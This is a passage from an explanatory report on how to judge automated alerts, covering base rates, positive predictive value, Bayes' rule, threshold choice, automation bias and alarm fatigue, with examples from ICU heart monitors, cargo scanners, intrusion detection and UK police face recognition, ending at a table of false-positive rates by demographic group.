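# Judging automated alerts: base rates, error rates, automation bias and alarm fatigue

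## What an alert does and does not tell the person who receives it

An automated detector is a machine or program that sends a signal, called an alert or alarm, when its measurements suggest that a particular danger is present. Examples include heart monitors, cargo scanners, face-recognition cameras and missile-warning radars. The alert usually goes to an operator, such as a nurse, air traffic controller, security analyst or police officer, who must decide whether to act. Because most of these dangers are rare and every detector sometimes errs, an operator may receive many false alerts for each true one.

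### A nurse and a heart monitor

In an intensive care unit, electrodes on a patient's chest connect to a bedside monitor, which sounds an asystole alarm when it detects no heartbeat for five or six seconds. If the heart has stopped, the nurse has to act at once. But the heart may be beating normally, with an electrical signal too weak for the monitor to detect.

It would help a nurse to know how often each type of alarm is true. Drew, Harris and colleagues measured this in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014). They stored a month of signals and alarms from five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, and four nurse scientists checked six types of heart-rhythm alarm against the recordings. Alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and pumps no blood, were true in 107 of 158 cases (68%). Alarms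 for asystole were true in 260 of 792 (33%), and those for ventricular tachycardia, a run of fast beats from the heart's lower chambers, in 502 of 3,861 (13%). All three types made the same continual triple beep, so a nurse who heard only the sound could not have told whether the alarm was likely to be true.

Even the 33% is an average over many beds. Patients whose heartbeats gave a weak signal in some leads (a lead is one electrical view of the heart) had many false alarms for a slow or absent heartbeat. One such patient accounted for 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms that the researchers checked, so the hospital's average was a poor guide to the alarms at that bedside. The screen did not always help staff judge an alarm, because it displayed only two of the seven available leads and often left out the one clean lead when a patient's movements corrupted the signal.

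An alarm can be true without requiring staff to act. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of those episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, and treatment guidelines advise against drugs for shorter ones. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, the international standard for medical alarms, IEC 60601-1-8, defines an alarm as actionable if staff should intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a patient's decline. A hospital that counts true alarms will therefore get a more favorable figure than one that counts actionable alarms.

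### The four outcomes

Each case a detector examines has one of four outcomes. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) illustrates them with an invented scanner that looks for explosives in air cargo. Of 10,100 items, 100 contain a bomb.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bomb** | 90 hits | 10 misses | 100 |
| **No bomb** | 500 false alarms | 9,500 correct silences | 10,000 |
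| **Total** | 590 | 9,510 | 10,100 |

Four measures come straight out of these counts.

| Measure | Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (sensitivity) | Of the items with a bomb, what share set off an alert? | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| False-positive rate | Of the harmless items, what share set off an alert? | 500 / 10,000 | 5% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Of the alerts, what share are true? | 90 / 590 | 15% |
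| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Of the silences, what share are right? | 9,500 / 9,510 | 99.9% |

Cazares calls the hit rate and the false-positive rate the developer's view. A developer testing the scanner knows which items hold a bomb, because the testers packed them, and wants to know how often the scanner flags items with and without bombs. The operator knows whether the scanner flagged a box and wants to know how likely it is to hold a bomb, which PPV and NPV describe. The two views give very different impressions of the same 10,100 items. A scanner that finds 90% of bombs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless boxes looks good on a test report, but the operator finds no bomb in about 85 of every 100 flagged boxes.

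In the cargo example, staff open every item that sets off an alert and load the rest onto the aircraft unexamined. Over some months they could count the true and false alerts and work out the PPV. They could not work out the hit rate, because the ten missed bombs were loaded unopened with the 9,500 harmless boxes. An operator's experience can therefore be a fair guide to how far to trust an alert, but it is a bad guide to how far to trust the absence of one.

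### Why "99% accurate" is no answer

Accuracy usually means the share of all cases that a detector gets right. The cargo scanner is right about 9,590 of 10,100 items, or 95%. If it were unplugged, it would never alert and would miss every bomb, but it would be right about all 10,000 harmless items, so its accuracy would rise to 99%. When a danger is rare, accuracy mostly measures how well a detector handles harmless cases.

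People also use "99 percent accurate" to describe a single error rate, which causes a different confusion. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case and clears 99% of healthy people. If 1,000 people are tested at random, about 11 will test positive, of whom one is ill. Someone who tests positive on this "99 percent accurate" test therefore has a 9% chance of having the disease.

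The same article reports that Welsh police ran face-recognition software on about 170,000 football fans at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff. The software flagged 2,470 people as possible matches for persons of interest, but 2,297 of the matches were wrong and only 173 were correct, a PPV of 7%. Yet the false matches came to only about 1.4% of the faces scanned, so a vendor could have claimed with some justification that the system was right about nearly 99% of innocent passers-by. These counts don't show how many wanted people the software missed.

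The measures also have confusing names. For the cargo scanner, the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert, is 5%, while the share of alerts that are false is 85%. Drew and colleagues give an overall figure of 88.8% in a results column headed "False Positive Rate", but this is the share of alarms that were false. A reader who took it for the usual false-positive rate would think that the monitor raised an alarm in nearly nine out of ten harmless situations.

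Strictly speaking, a heart monitor has no false-positive rate, because it measures a continuous signal and nobody can count the times it correctly gave no alarm. Cazares explains that engineers often count such a detector's false alarms per hour, or per unit of area or distance, and call the result the false alarm rate. An operator who hears that a detector has "a low false alarm rate" should ask what the false alarms are counted against.

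### Base rate and threshold

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all cases in which the danger is present. For the cargo scanner it is 100 out of 10,100, or about 1%, and it does not depend on the scanner. To show how much the base rate matters, Cazares sends the 590 flagged items through a second, more expensive scanner with a hit rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 4%. Of its 108 alerts, 88 are true, a PPV of 81%. Most of the improvement over the first scanner's PPV comes from the higher base rate, because the first scanner has cleared most of the harmless items and about 15% of those left contain a bomb. A second copy of the cheaper scanner would have reached a PPV of about 76%, provided its errors were independent of the first copy's.

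Most detectors compute a score and alert when it passes a threshold that somebody has chosen. Cazares (2015), in the manuscript version of *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, explains that a detector with a low threshold will catch more of the real threats but also flag more of the harmless cases and have a lower PPV. Many false alerts may therefore result from a deliberate decision that a miss would be worse. An operator who does not know about that decision may conclude that the machine is bad.

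These figures are all averages over a set of cases. In some circumstances, called failure conditions, a detector errs far more often than its average, as the heart monitor did when signals were weak.

### How operators respond

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting on an alert, as when a nurse runs to the bed. Reliance is taking no precautions while the detector is silent, as when she stays away from a quiet bed because the monitor would have sounded if something were wrong. An operator's compliance should depend on the PPV and her reliance on the NPV. With the cargo scanner, she would therefore have good reason to doubt each alert and to relax during silences.

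Trust calibration is the match between how much an operator trusts a detector and how much trust it deserves in the case at hand. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. Their examples include the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation failed and the crew did not step in, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. They also argue that trust should change when circumstances affect what the machine can do. For example, a nurse with well-calibrated trust would believe the same monitor more at a bed where conditions make it more reliable.

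Automation bias means following a wrong alert, or missing something the detector did not flag, because one relied on the machine instead of checking. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka calls the first mistake a commission error and the second an omission error, and describes an experiment that produced both. Eighty students did a simple simulated flying task with 100 events. Some had an automated aid that prompted them, and the experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always right. When the aid gave no prompt on six events, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid and had to watch the gauges themselves. On six other events the prompt contradicted the instruments, and students followed it 3.92 times on average.

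These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They also did better over all 100 events than the students without it (88.67 correct responses against 83.68), so using the aid was not in itself a mistake. Their mistake was failing to check the gauges when doing so would have prevented an error. Students are not pilots, but experience may offer little protection. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, reports that complacency about automation affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

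Alarm fatigue is a slower or missing response after exposure to many alarms that needed no action. The term comes from hospitals and is loosely defined. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 publications in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* and found that many gave no formal definition. Their working definition includes sensory overload and emotional strain, and they allow that too many true alarms can also cause the condition. The cry-wolf effect is narrower. It is a drop in compliance that occurs because the operator has learned from earlier false alarms that the detector is often wrong.

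Two incidents that Cazares recounts from newspaper reports show why the distinction matters. After an Amtrak train collision near Baltimore killed 15 people in 1987, investigators found tape around a warning whistle in the locomotive cab. Crews sometimes muffled the whistle because the sound annoyed them. At Los Angeles airport in 2006, controllers switched off the sound of a radar warning system after a false alarm, and two days later a departing turboprop narrowly missed a regional jet. The controllers might have left the sound on if the system had been more accurate, but it is less clear that greater accuracy would have stopped train crews from muffling the whistle.

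### The claim and the evidence

An operator who knows a detector's hit rate and false-positive rate still needs the base rate to work out the PPV. These error rates may not always be necessary for judging an alert, although the cargo example suggests they are. A nurse who has learned that one in three asystole alarms on her ward is true can do without them, and a nurse who can feel for a pulse may hardly need the PPV.

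An operator who receives an alert may lack any of three kinds of information. She may not know the base rate. The developer cannot supply this, but past records from the site where the detector is used might. She may not know the detector's average error rates, which the developer should have from testing. Or she may know both but not the conditions in which the detector fails, and so apply accurate averages to a case they don't fit. This last gap is the hardest for her to notice, because an alert produced in those conditions may look the same as any other.

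The mathematics comes first because probability theory can establish what an ideal operator would need to know. Evidence on how much error rates vary with circumstances follows. Experiments then test whether real people use such knowledge. Some let participants learn an alarm's quality by using it, while others tell them the error rates. Experiments can isolate a cause, but usually in a simplified task with little at stake. Records from hospitals, air traffic control, tornado warning and computer security involve real stakes, but many causes act at once. Incident reports come next, covering missile warnings, a school gun detector and a security alert at an AI company. They can show in detail how one judgement went wrong or right, but not how often that happens. Laws and technical standards come last because they determine how much of this information an operator has a right to receive.

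## How base rates and error rates fix the meaning of an alert

An operator who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is that the danger is real. Bayes' rule gives this probability, called the positive predictive value (PPV), from the base rate, the hit rate and the false-positive rate.

### Bayes' rule in counts, as a formula and as odds

Suppose a detector with a hit rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1% examines a million cases, half of them dangerous. It flags 495,000 of the 500,000 dangerous cases and 5,000 of the 500,000 harmless ones, so 99% of its alerts are true. If dangerous cases are rarer, a smaller share of the same detector's alerts are true.

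| Base rate | Dangerous cases | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | about 1% |

The bottom row matches an example in Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), where a "99% accurate" medical test is used to detect a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Axelsson admits that the result surprised him. People tend to judge such cases by the test's accuracy and overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

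As a formula, Bayes' rule reads:

PPV = (base rate × hit rate) / (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The numerator of the PPV is the share of all cases that produce a true alert, and the denominator is the share that produce any alert. For the middle row of the table, the numerator is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. False alerts add 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 to the denominator, which makes it 0.0198, so the PPV is 0.5.

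The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the number of dangerous cases with the number of harmless ones. A base rate of 1 in 100 means odds of 1 to 99.

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × (hit rate / false-positive rate)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. For this detector it is 99, meaning that the detector is 99 times as likely to flag a dangerous case as a harmless one. An alert therefore changes odds of 1 to 99 into 99 to 99, or even odds, and odds of 1 to 9,999 into 99 to 9,999, or about 1 to 101. A device that alerted at random would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so its alerts would not change the odds.

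The cargo scanner from the previous section has a likelihood ratio of 90/5, or 18. With one bomb for every 100 harmless items, an alert raises the odds from 1:100 to 18:100, which gives the same PPV of 15% as before. An alert from a second copy of the scanner would multiply the odds by 18 again, to 324:100, but only if the two copies err independently. If the same harmless objects trigger both copies, the second alert raises the odds much less.

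### When the false-positive rate is unknown

Suppose the base rate is 1 in 1,000, the hit rate is 90%, and nobody has told the operator the false-positive rate. A million cases then include 1,000 dangerous ones, and the detector flags 900 of those.

| False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 900 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
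| 0.001% | 90,000 | 900 | 10 | 99% |

The operator sees the same alert in all three rows, but it is almost certainly false in one, about as likely true as false in another, and almost certainly true in the third. She cannot tell which case she is in from the alert alone.

Not knowing the hit rate does much less harm to her judgement of an alert. If the detector in the middle row caught only 45% of dangers instead of 90%, its PPV would fall from 47% to 31%. Halving the hit rate only halves the likelihood ratio, whereas the false-positive rates of plausible detectors differ by factors of a thousand or more. The hit rate matters more when the detector gives no alert. In a million cases, the detector misses 100 dangers at a 90% hit rate and 550 at 45%.

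### When a low PPV is worth acting on

Whether to act also depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the cost of a needless response and M the cost of a miss. An operator who responds has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because her response is wasted if there is no danger. If she does nothing, her expected cost is p × M. Responding is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

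respond when p > F / (F + M)

A low PPV alone is no reason to ignore an alert. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a needless response, the operator should respond whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1%. She would therefore be right to answer an alert with a PPV of 2%, even though 98 in every 100 such alerts are false.

The three detectors above differ in their false-positive rates, but with these costs, ignoring all the alerts costs 900 × 99 = 89,100 for each. Responding to all of them costs 99,900 with the worst detector, slightly more than ignoring them, but only 999 with the middle one. The two choices cost the same at a false-positive rate of about 9%. An operator who knows that the true rate is well below 9% can therefore decide to respond, even if she cannot tell whether the PPV is 47% or 99%. She may need only a rough limit on an error rate, and that limit depends on the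 costs.

An alert is worth answering if missing one real threat would do more harm than responding to all the false alerts that come with each true one. The cargo scanner gives 5.6 false alerts for each true one, and a missed bomb would surely do more harm than 5.6 needless openings, so staff should open flagged boxes. Scientific American makes the same point about fire alarms. Most are false, but the disruption is small compared with the lives saved.

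The same rule applies when the scanner does not alert. The cargo scanner passes 950 harmless boxes for each bomb it misses. If missing a bomb is worse than 950 needless openings, staff should open every box, whether or not the scanner alerts. The scanner's output should affect what they do only when a miss is between 5.6 and 950 times as bad as a needless opening. An airline that considers losing an aircraft far worse than 950 needless openings cannot rely on this scanner alone, even though its NPV is 99.9%.

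M and F are often harder to estimate than the probabilities. M is the harm that a response would have prevented, so it is small if the response usually comes too late. F includes the attention that a needless response takes from other alerts. If an analyst receives 100 alerts a day and can investigate only 20, each wasted investigation leaves another alert unexamined. The simple rule leaves out this limit because it treats each alert separately.

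### Choosing the threshold

Signal detection theory describes how a detector's error rates depend on its threshold, called the criterion. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, set out its simplest version. The detector gives every case a score. The scores of harmless and dangerous cases form two bell curves with the same spread, but dangerous cases have a higher average. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d-prime, and the curves overlap less as it grows. Better sensors or software can raise d-prime, but moving the criterion only trades misses against false alarms.

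The next table shows results for a detector with a d-prime of 3 when the danger has a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Thresholds are in standard deviations above the average score for harmless cases.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-positive rate | False alerts per million cases | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 16% | 158,500 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 84% | 2.3% | 22,700 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.13% | 1,350 | 27% |
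| 4 | 16% | 0.003% | 32 | 83% |

The first and last rows describe the same machine at different thresholds. The last row's PPV is far higher, but at that setting the machine misses 84% of the dangers, so comparing only the PPVs would be misleading. Engineers often plot the hit rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Axelsson explains that a sensible detector's curve lies above the diagonal, the line on which the two rates are equal and a detector does no better than chance.

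The best threshold follows from the cost rule, because a detector should alert whenever a score makes the probability of danger greater than F / (F + M). In the notation used here, the formula that Douer and Meyer give for the best criterion is:

likelihood ratio at the threshold = ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (F / M)

This likelihood ratio compares how common a particular score is among dangerous cases with how common it is among harmless ones. Douer and Meyer state the formula for a person who decides alone, but it also applies to a machine if somebody acts on every alert.

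If 1 in 1,000 cases is dangerous and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula gives a likelihood ratio of about 10. For the detector in the table, this means a threshold of 2.3, a hit rate of 77% and a PPV of 6%. If the two mistakes are equally bad and the base rate stays the same, the best threshold rises to 3.8. The detector then catches only 21% of the dangers, but 75% of its alerts are true. If a miss is 99 times as bad and half of all cases are dangerous, the threshold should fall to about zero, and the detector should flag roughly half of the harmless cases.

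An operator who gets 15 false alerts for every true one may therefore be using a detector with the right threshold for a rare and serious danger. The PPV of 6% is also an average over weak and strong alerts. A case that scores just above the threshold has a 1% chance of being dangerous, while one that scores 4 has a 64% chance. The two cases look alike if the operator sees only a red light. Showing her the score would help if she knew what it meant.

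### The operator as a second detector

These calculations assume that somebody acts on every alert without checking it, but most operators check for themselves first. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated the machine and the person as two noisy detectors with partly overlapping information. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the machine alone the best balance of hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold does not give the best results for the person and machine together, and that adjusting it to the operator's workload could improve those results a lot.

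*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) concludes more specifically from Sorkin and Woods's analysis that a person and machine together may do better than the person alone only if the machine's false-alarm rate is fairly low. This conflicts with the cost rule, which favors a low threshold, and therefore more false alarms, when misses are serious. The cost rule assumes that an operator can answer the hundredth alert of the day as well as the first, whereas Sorkin and Woods consider an operator whose attention is limited. A busy operator may check a large number of alerts so badly that the extra hits from a lower threshold are lost.

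Douer and Meyer describe how an ideal operator would combine an alert with what she sees. She would start from the PPV instead of the base rate, and so would need less evidence of her own before she declared a danger. During silence she would start from a lower probability and need more. Suppose that she sees something 20 times more common in dangerous cases than in harmless ones. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and no detector, this gives her a 2% probability of danger. If a detector with a PPV of 47% has also alerted, the probability is 95%. (Her evidence has to be separate from the machine's, because an operator who looks again at the signal that set off the alert is partly counting the same evidence twice.)

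An operator who checks an alert herself usually still needs to know how good the detector is, unless her check is almost conclusive, as when she feels for a pulse or opens the box.

### Collisions and computer intrusions

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that better sensors would not be enough to solve the problem in cars. Reliable, cheap radar and good software already made sensitive warning systems possible. But collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of warnings would come before an actual collision, even with a high hit rate and a low false-positive rate. Experience with other technologies also suggested that drivers would dislike the false warnings.

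Axelsson worked out how low an intrusion detector's false-positive rate would have to be. He imagined a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. If ten records count as one event, the detector examines 100,000 events a day, and two of them are intrusions.

Even if the detector catches every intrusion, it needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for its PPV to reach 66%. The security officer then gets two true alarms and one false alarm a day. With a more realistic hit rate of 70% and the same false-positive rate, the PPV is 58%. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which would look excellent in most test reports, the officer gets about 100 false alarms a day and the PPV falls to 2%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion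 detector's performance, and that developers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect to catch.

He then compared this requirement with published test results. Detectors that flag any unusual behavior had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that look for known attack patterns came close to the requirement, but he doubted that the results would carry over to real networks. For several systems, he estimated that only between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 alarms would be correct. Those results are a poor guide to products sold today, but the arithmetic still holds. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher and colleagues, 2022) returned to that arithmetic and argued that researchers should analyze false positives as deeply as true positives.

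Axelsson's inputs are less reliable than his arithmetic. He acknowledges that he assumed the base rate and that someone should measure it. His choice of ten records per event also affects the number of false alarms. A false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce ten a day if applied to each record, but one if applied to each event.

Axelsson's conclusion about the 2% PPV is partly a claim about how people respond to alarms. By the cost rule, an alarm with a PPV of 2% is worth investigating if a missed intrusion costs more than about 50 wasted investigations. Axelsson accepted that an officer could in theory work through all the alarms in his example, but expected her to learn to ignore them. Nobody had tested this in computer security, so he relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants. Later experiments have measured how people respond to alarms that are usually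 false.

### The 2017 football final in Cardiff

In the face-recognition trial at the Champions League final, for example, 173 of 2,470 alerts (7%) were correct. South Wales Police made the counts, and Wired obtained them through a freedom-of-information request, according to Fortune (2018). BBC News, in *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League*, and Police Professional, in *Facial recognition proves 'more than a match'*, report the same counts, but they and Fortune all rely on the police's figures, so the three reports do not confirm one another.

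*An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018) is an independent account of the force's system. Software compared faces filmed by cameras in vans and at fixed sites with a watchlist of about 1,200 images. When the similarity score passed a threshold, the software showed both pictures to an operator. If she thought they matched, she could send officers to stop the person and check their identity.

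An alert with a PPV of 7% may well justify a glance at two photographs, but it would be a poor reason to arrest somebody, and the police did not treat it as one. The chief constable told BBC News that officers had not arrested anyone wrongly, though that is the force's own assessment. A needless stop mainly burdens the person stopped, so a force that counted only its officers' time would set its threshold too low.

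The evaluation also undermines the false-positive rate of 1.4% that the previous section calculated from Scientific American's account. That calculation treated 170,000 as the number of faces scanned. According to Davies and colleagues, it was an advance estimate of how many fans would be in the city, and more than 310,000 people were in Cardiff on the day. Neither figure is a count of scanned faces, so we can't calculate the false-positive rate from either. The base rate is also uncertain, because the police could hardly know which suspects had come. But even if everyone on the watchlist had been in a crowd of 170,000, they would have made up less than 1% of it.

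People can calculate the PPV just by counting alerts and their outcomes. In Cardiff, for example, they could estimate how often an alert was true without knowing the error rates.

### Counting outcomes instead

Staff who open every flagged cargo box, or who check a hospital ward's alarms against stored signals, can learn the PPV from their own records without using Bayes' rule. This is the strongest objection to the claim that nobody can judge an alert without error rates.

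An operator who knows the base rate but not the outcomes can still work out the maximum share of alerts that could be true by counting the alerts. If a million cases include about 1,000 dangers and the detector alerts 100,000 times, at most about 1% of those alerts can be true, counting one alert per danger. This is only an upper limit, so a detector that alerts 1,000 times might have found all the dangers or none of them.

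Estimating the PPV by counting outcomes takes many alerts when the PPV is low. If the true PPV were 20%, an operator would still have about a one-in-nine chance of seeing ten false alerts in a row. If it were 1%, the level at which the costs of 1 and 99 make a response just worthwhile, the chance of 300 false alerts in a row would still be about 5%, and 300 alerts take 25 years at one a month. Ten false alarms therefore give an operator no statistical grounds for giving up on such a detector, and the rarest dangers will never produce enough alerts for anyone to estimate the PPV this way.

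She also has to find out what happened after each alert, which was hard in Cardiff. Davies and colleagues list 2,710 alerts from the police's first algorithm, which ran at three events, including the final. Operators judged 94 true and 1,962 false, and the outcome of the other 654 is unknown. The PPV could be anywhere from 3.5%, if all the unknown alerts were false, to 28%, if all were true. Even the known outcomes were operators' judgements, so a wanted person whom an operator failed to recognize would count as a false alert. For the final alone, the evaluators put the share of true alerts at 3%, less than half the police's figure.

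The way people respond to an alert can hide whether it was correct. A driver who brakes at a collision warning may never learn whether she would have crashed. In other jobs, operators investigate only the alerts that look convincing, so their records make the detector seem better than it is.

Old counts can also mislead after somebody changes the detector. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 on the detector with a d-prime of 3 would cut its PPV from 27% to 3.6%. The operator would see nearly 13 times as many alerts and, unless somebody told her about the change, might take this for a real rise in danger. In Cardiff, operators could set the threshold themselves, and the supplier later replaced the algorithm. Davies and colleagues report that the share of true alerts rose from 3% at the final to 46% at later rugby matches, so the figure from the final would have understated the later share by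 a factor of 15. They attribute the rise to the new algorithm and to operators' growing familiarity with the settings.

A change in the base rate is easier to correct for. Suppose the cargo scanner moves to an airport where one item in 10,000 contains a bomb. The operator's old records lead her to expect a PPV of 15%, but it is now about 0.2%. If she knows both base rates, she can work out the new PPV without knowing the error rates, because the odds of a bomb before an alert are 100 times lower and so the odds after an alert are too. Her correction holds only if the scanner has the same error rates with the new airport's cargo as it did with the old.

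## When the error rate changes with circumstances

A detector's error rates often depend on where, when and on whom people use it, so the cargo scanner may well err more often at the new airport than at the old one. Even if the developer publishes a correct average and an operator applies Bayes' rule to it correctly, she may still badly misjudge a particular alert.

### An average that fits no alert

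Suppose one case in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 90% of dangers. It flags 0.01% of harmless cases in normal conditions and 5% in bad conditions, which cover 1% of all cases. The table shows the results for ten million cases if dangers are equally common in both conditions.

| Condition | Cases | Dangers | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9,900,000 | 990 | 891 | 990 | 47% |
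| Bad | 100,000 | 10 | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| All | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 5,990 | 13% |

A developer could truthfully publish the average false-positive rate of 0.06%. An operator who used it would wrongly give every alert a 13% chance of being true. That figure is too low for normal conditions, where nearly half of the alerts are true, and too high for the bad condition, where only 9 out of 5,009 are.

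The bad condition covers 1% of cases but produces 73% of the alerts. An alert is therefore evidence about the detector as well as the danger, because it raises the chance that the detector is working in the bad condition from 1% to 73%. Even if failure conditions are rare, an operator who receives an alert has good reason to check for one.

Relying on the average can lead her to respond too often or too rarely. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless response, she should respond to any alert with more than a 1% chance of being real. Going by the average, she would answer every alert, including those in the bad condition, where 5,000 are false and only nine are real. If a miss is only four times as bad as a needless response, an alert needs a 20% chance of being real. Going by the average, she would ignore every alert, including the normal ones, which are real 47% of the time. Knowing which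 condition she is in changes the right response whenever a miss is between about 1.1 and 556 times as bad as a needless response.

An operator may or may not be able to detect the problem from her own records. Imagine 100 sites with 100,000 cases each, where one site is always in the bad condition and the others never are. The operator at the bad site gets 5,009 alerts, nine of them true, and soon learns that her detector is poor. Operators at the other sites each get about 19 alerts, nine of them true. But if every site is in the bad condition 1% of the time, for example when it rains, each operator gets about 69 alerts, nine of them true. Unless she also records the weather, she will learn only the overall PPV of 13%, not how it differs between wet and dry conditions.

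### Where failure conditions come from

Sensor artifacts are a common source of false alarms. An artifact is a pattern that the sensor or its surroundings create in the signal, such as the weak trace behind many false asystole alarms. A nurse can recognize an artifact if she sees the raw signal from several leads, or a measure of signal quality beside the alarm.

A detector may also be used on people or in places unlike those in its test data. The developer of a cargo scanner might have tested it on boxes of machine parts, while the operator mostly scans frozen fish. The operator needs a description of the test cases to notice the mismatch, and separate results for cases like hers to correct for it.

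The base rate may also change, and recent local records of how often the danger occurs would show this. Sometimes the base rate and the error rates change together, as when a storm both causes accidents and disturbs the sensors. If dangers were 100 times as common in the bad condition as in the example above, 15% of the alerts would be true instead of 0.2%. An operator who knew only that the detector works badly in storms might wrongly ignore its alerts.

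Error rates can also drift over time, or jump when a supplier updates the software, while the screen looks the same. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, tested the face-search software in the Police National Database after an update in 2021. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office found the new version returned seven times as many correct matches. An officer's experience with the old version would have been a poor guide to the new one. Operators need notice of each update, with fresh test results, because the same score may mean something different after the update. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) warns that thresholds for different face-recognition algorithms are not directly comparable.

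An operator without any of this information may still notice a sudden surge in alerts. The detector in the example alerts about once in 5,300 cases in normal conditions and once in 20 in bad conditions. A surge may mean that the error rate has risen, but a real attack could also cause one.

### When a second alert adds little

An operator who doubts an alert may wait for another one, or consult a second detector. How much this helps depends on whether the two share their errors. In the odds form of Bayes' rule:

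odds after both alerts = odds before × (first hit rate / first false-positive rate) × (second hit rate / second false-positive rate, *among cases the first has flagged*)

If the detectors err independently, the last fraction is the second detector's ordinary likelihood ratio. If both read the same faulty signal, the second will flag nearly every case the first flagged, whether dangerous or harmless. The fraction is then close to 1, so the second alert barely changes the odds.

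The next table shows how many cases out of ten million trigger alerts from both the detector in the two-condition example and a second copy of it.

| How the copies err | True double alerts | False double alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, at the average rate | 810 | 4 | 99.6% |
| Independently within each condition, but the bad condition affects both | 810 | 250 | 76% |
| Always together, because they share a sensor | 900 | 5,990 | 13% |

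An operator who multiplies by the average likelihood ratio twice would expect four false double alerts, as in the top row. The middle row could describe two cameras with separate electronics in the same fog. Neither camera affects the other, but the fog makes both err more often, so she gets 250 false double alerts. If both alerts come from a shared sensor, the second adds no information.

Repeated alerts from one machine may also share a cause, which makes repetition weaker evidence that the alerts are correct. A patient's weak signal may cause ten false alarms, and a single cause led a Soviet satellite system to falsely report a series of missile launches in 1983. Repetition is better evidence when brief, random noise causes most false alerts, because the noise will probably have gone by the next measurement.

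A crude check can be more useful than a second copy of a good detector if it fails for different reasons. If a check has a hit rate of 90%, a false-positive rate of 5%, and errors independent of the detector's, using it on all 6,890 alerts in the example would raise the PPV from 13% to 73%. A nurse's pulse check has this advantage because it does not depend on the electrodes.

### Face-recognition errors by group

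British police use face recognition to identify people in images from sources such as security cameras, phones and doorbells. They make around 25,000 searches a month of about 19 million photographs of people taken into custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software gives each photograph a similarity score and can return those above a threshold as possible matches.

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested this software for the Home Office. It used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, with some teenage police cadets. The testers ran 3,513 searches for people whose photographs were in a collection of about 180,000 custody images, and 3,914 searches for people whose photographs were not. Any match in the second set of searches was false. The table gives the hit rate for all volunteers, followed by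 false-positive rates.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False positives: all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

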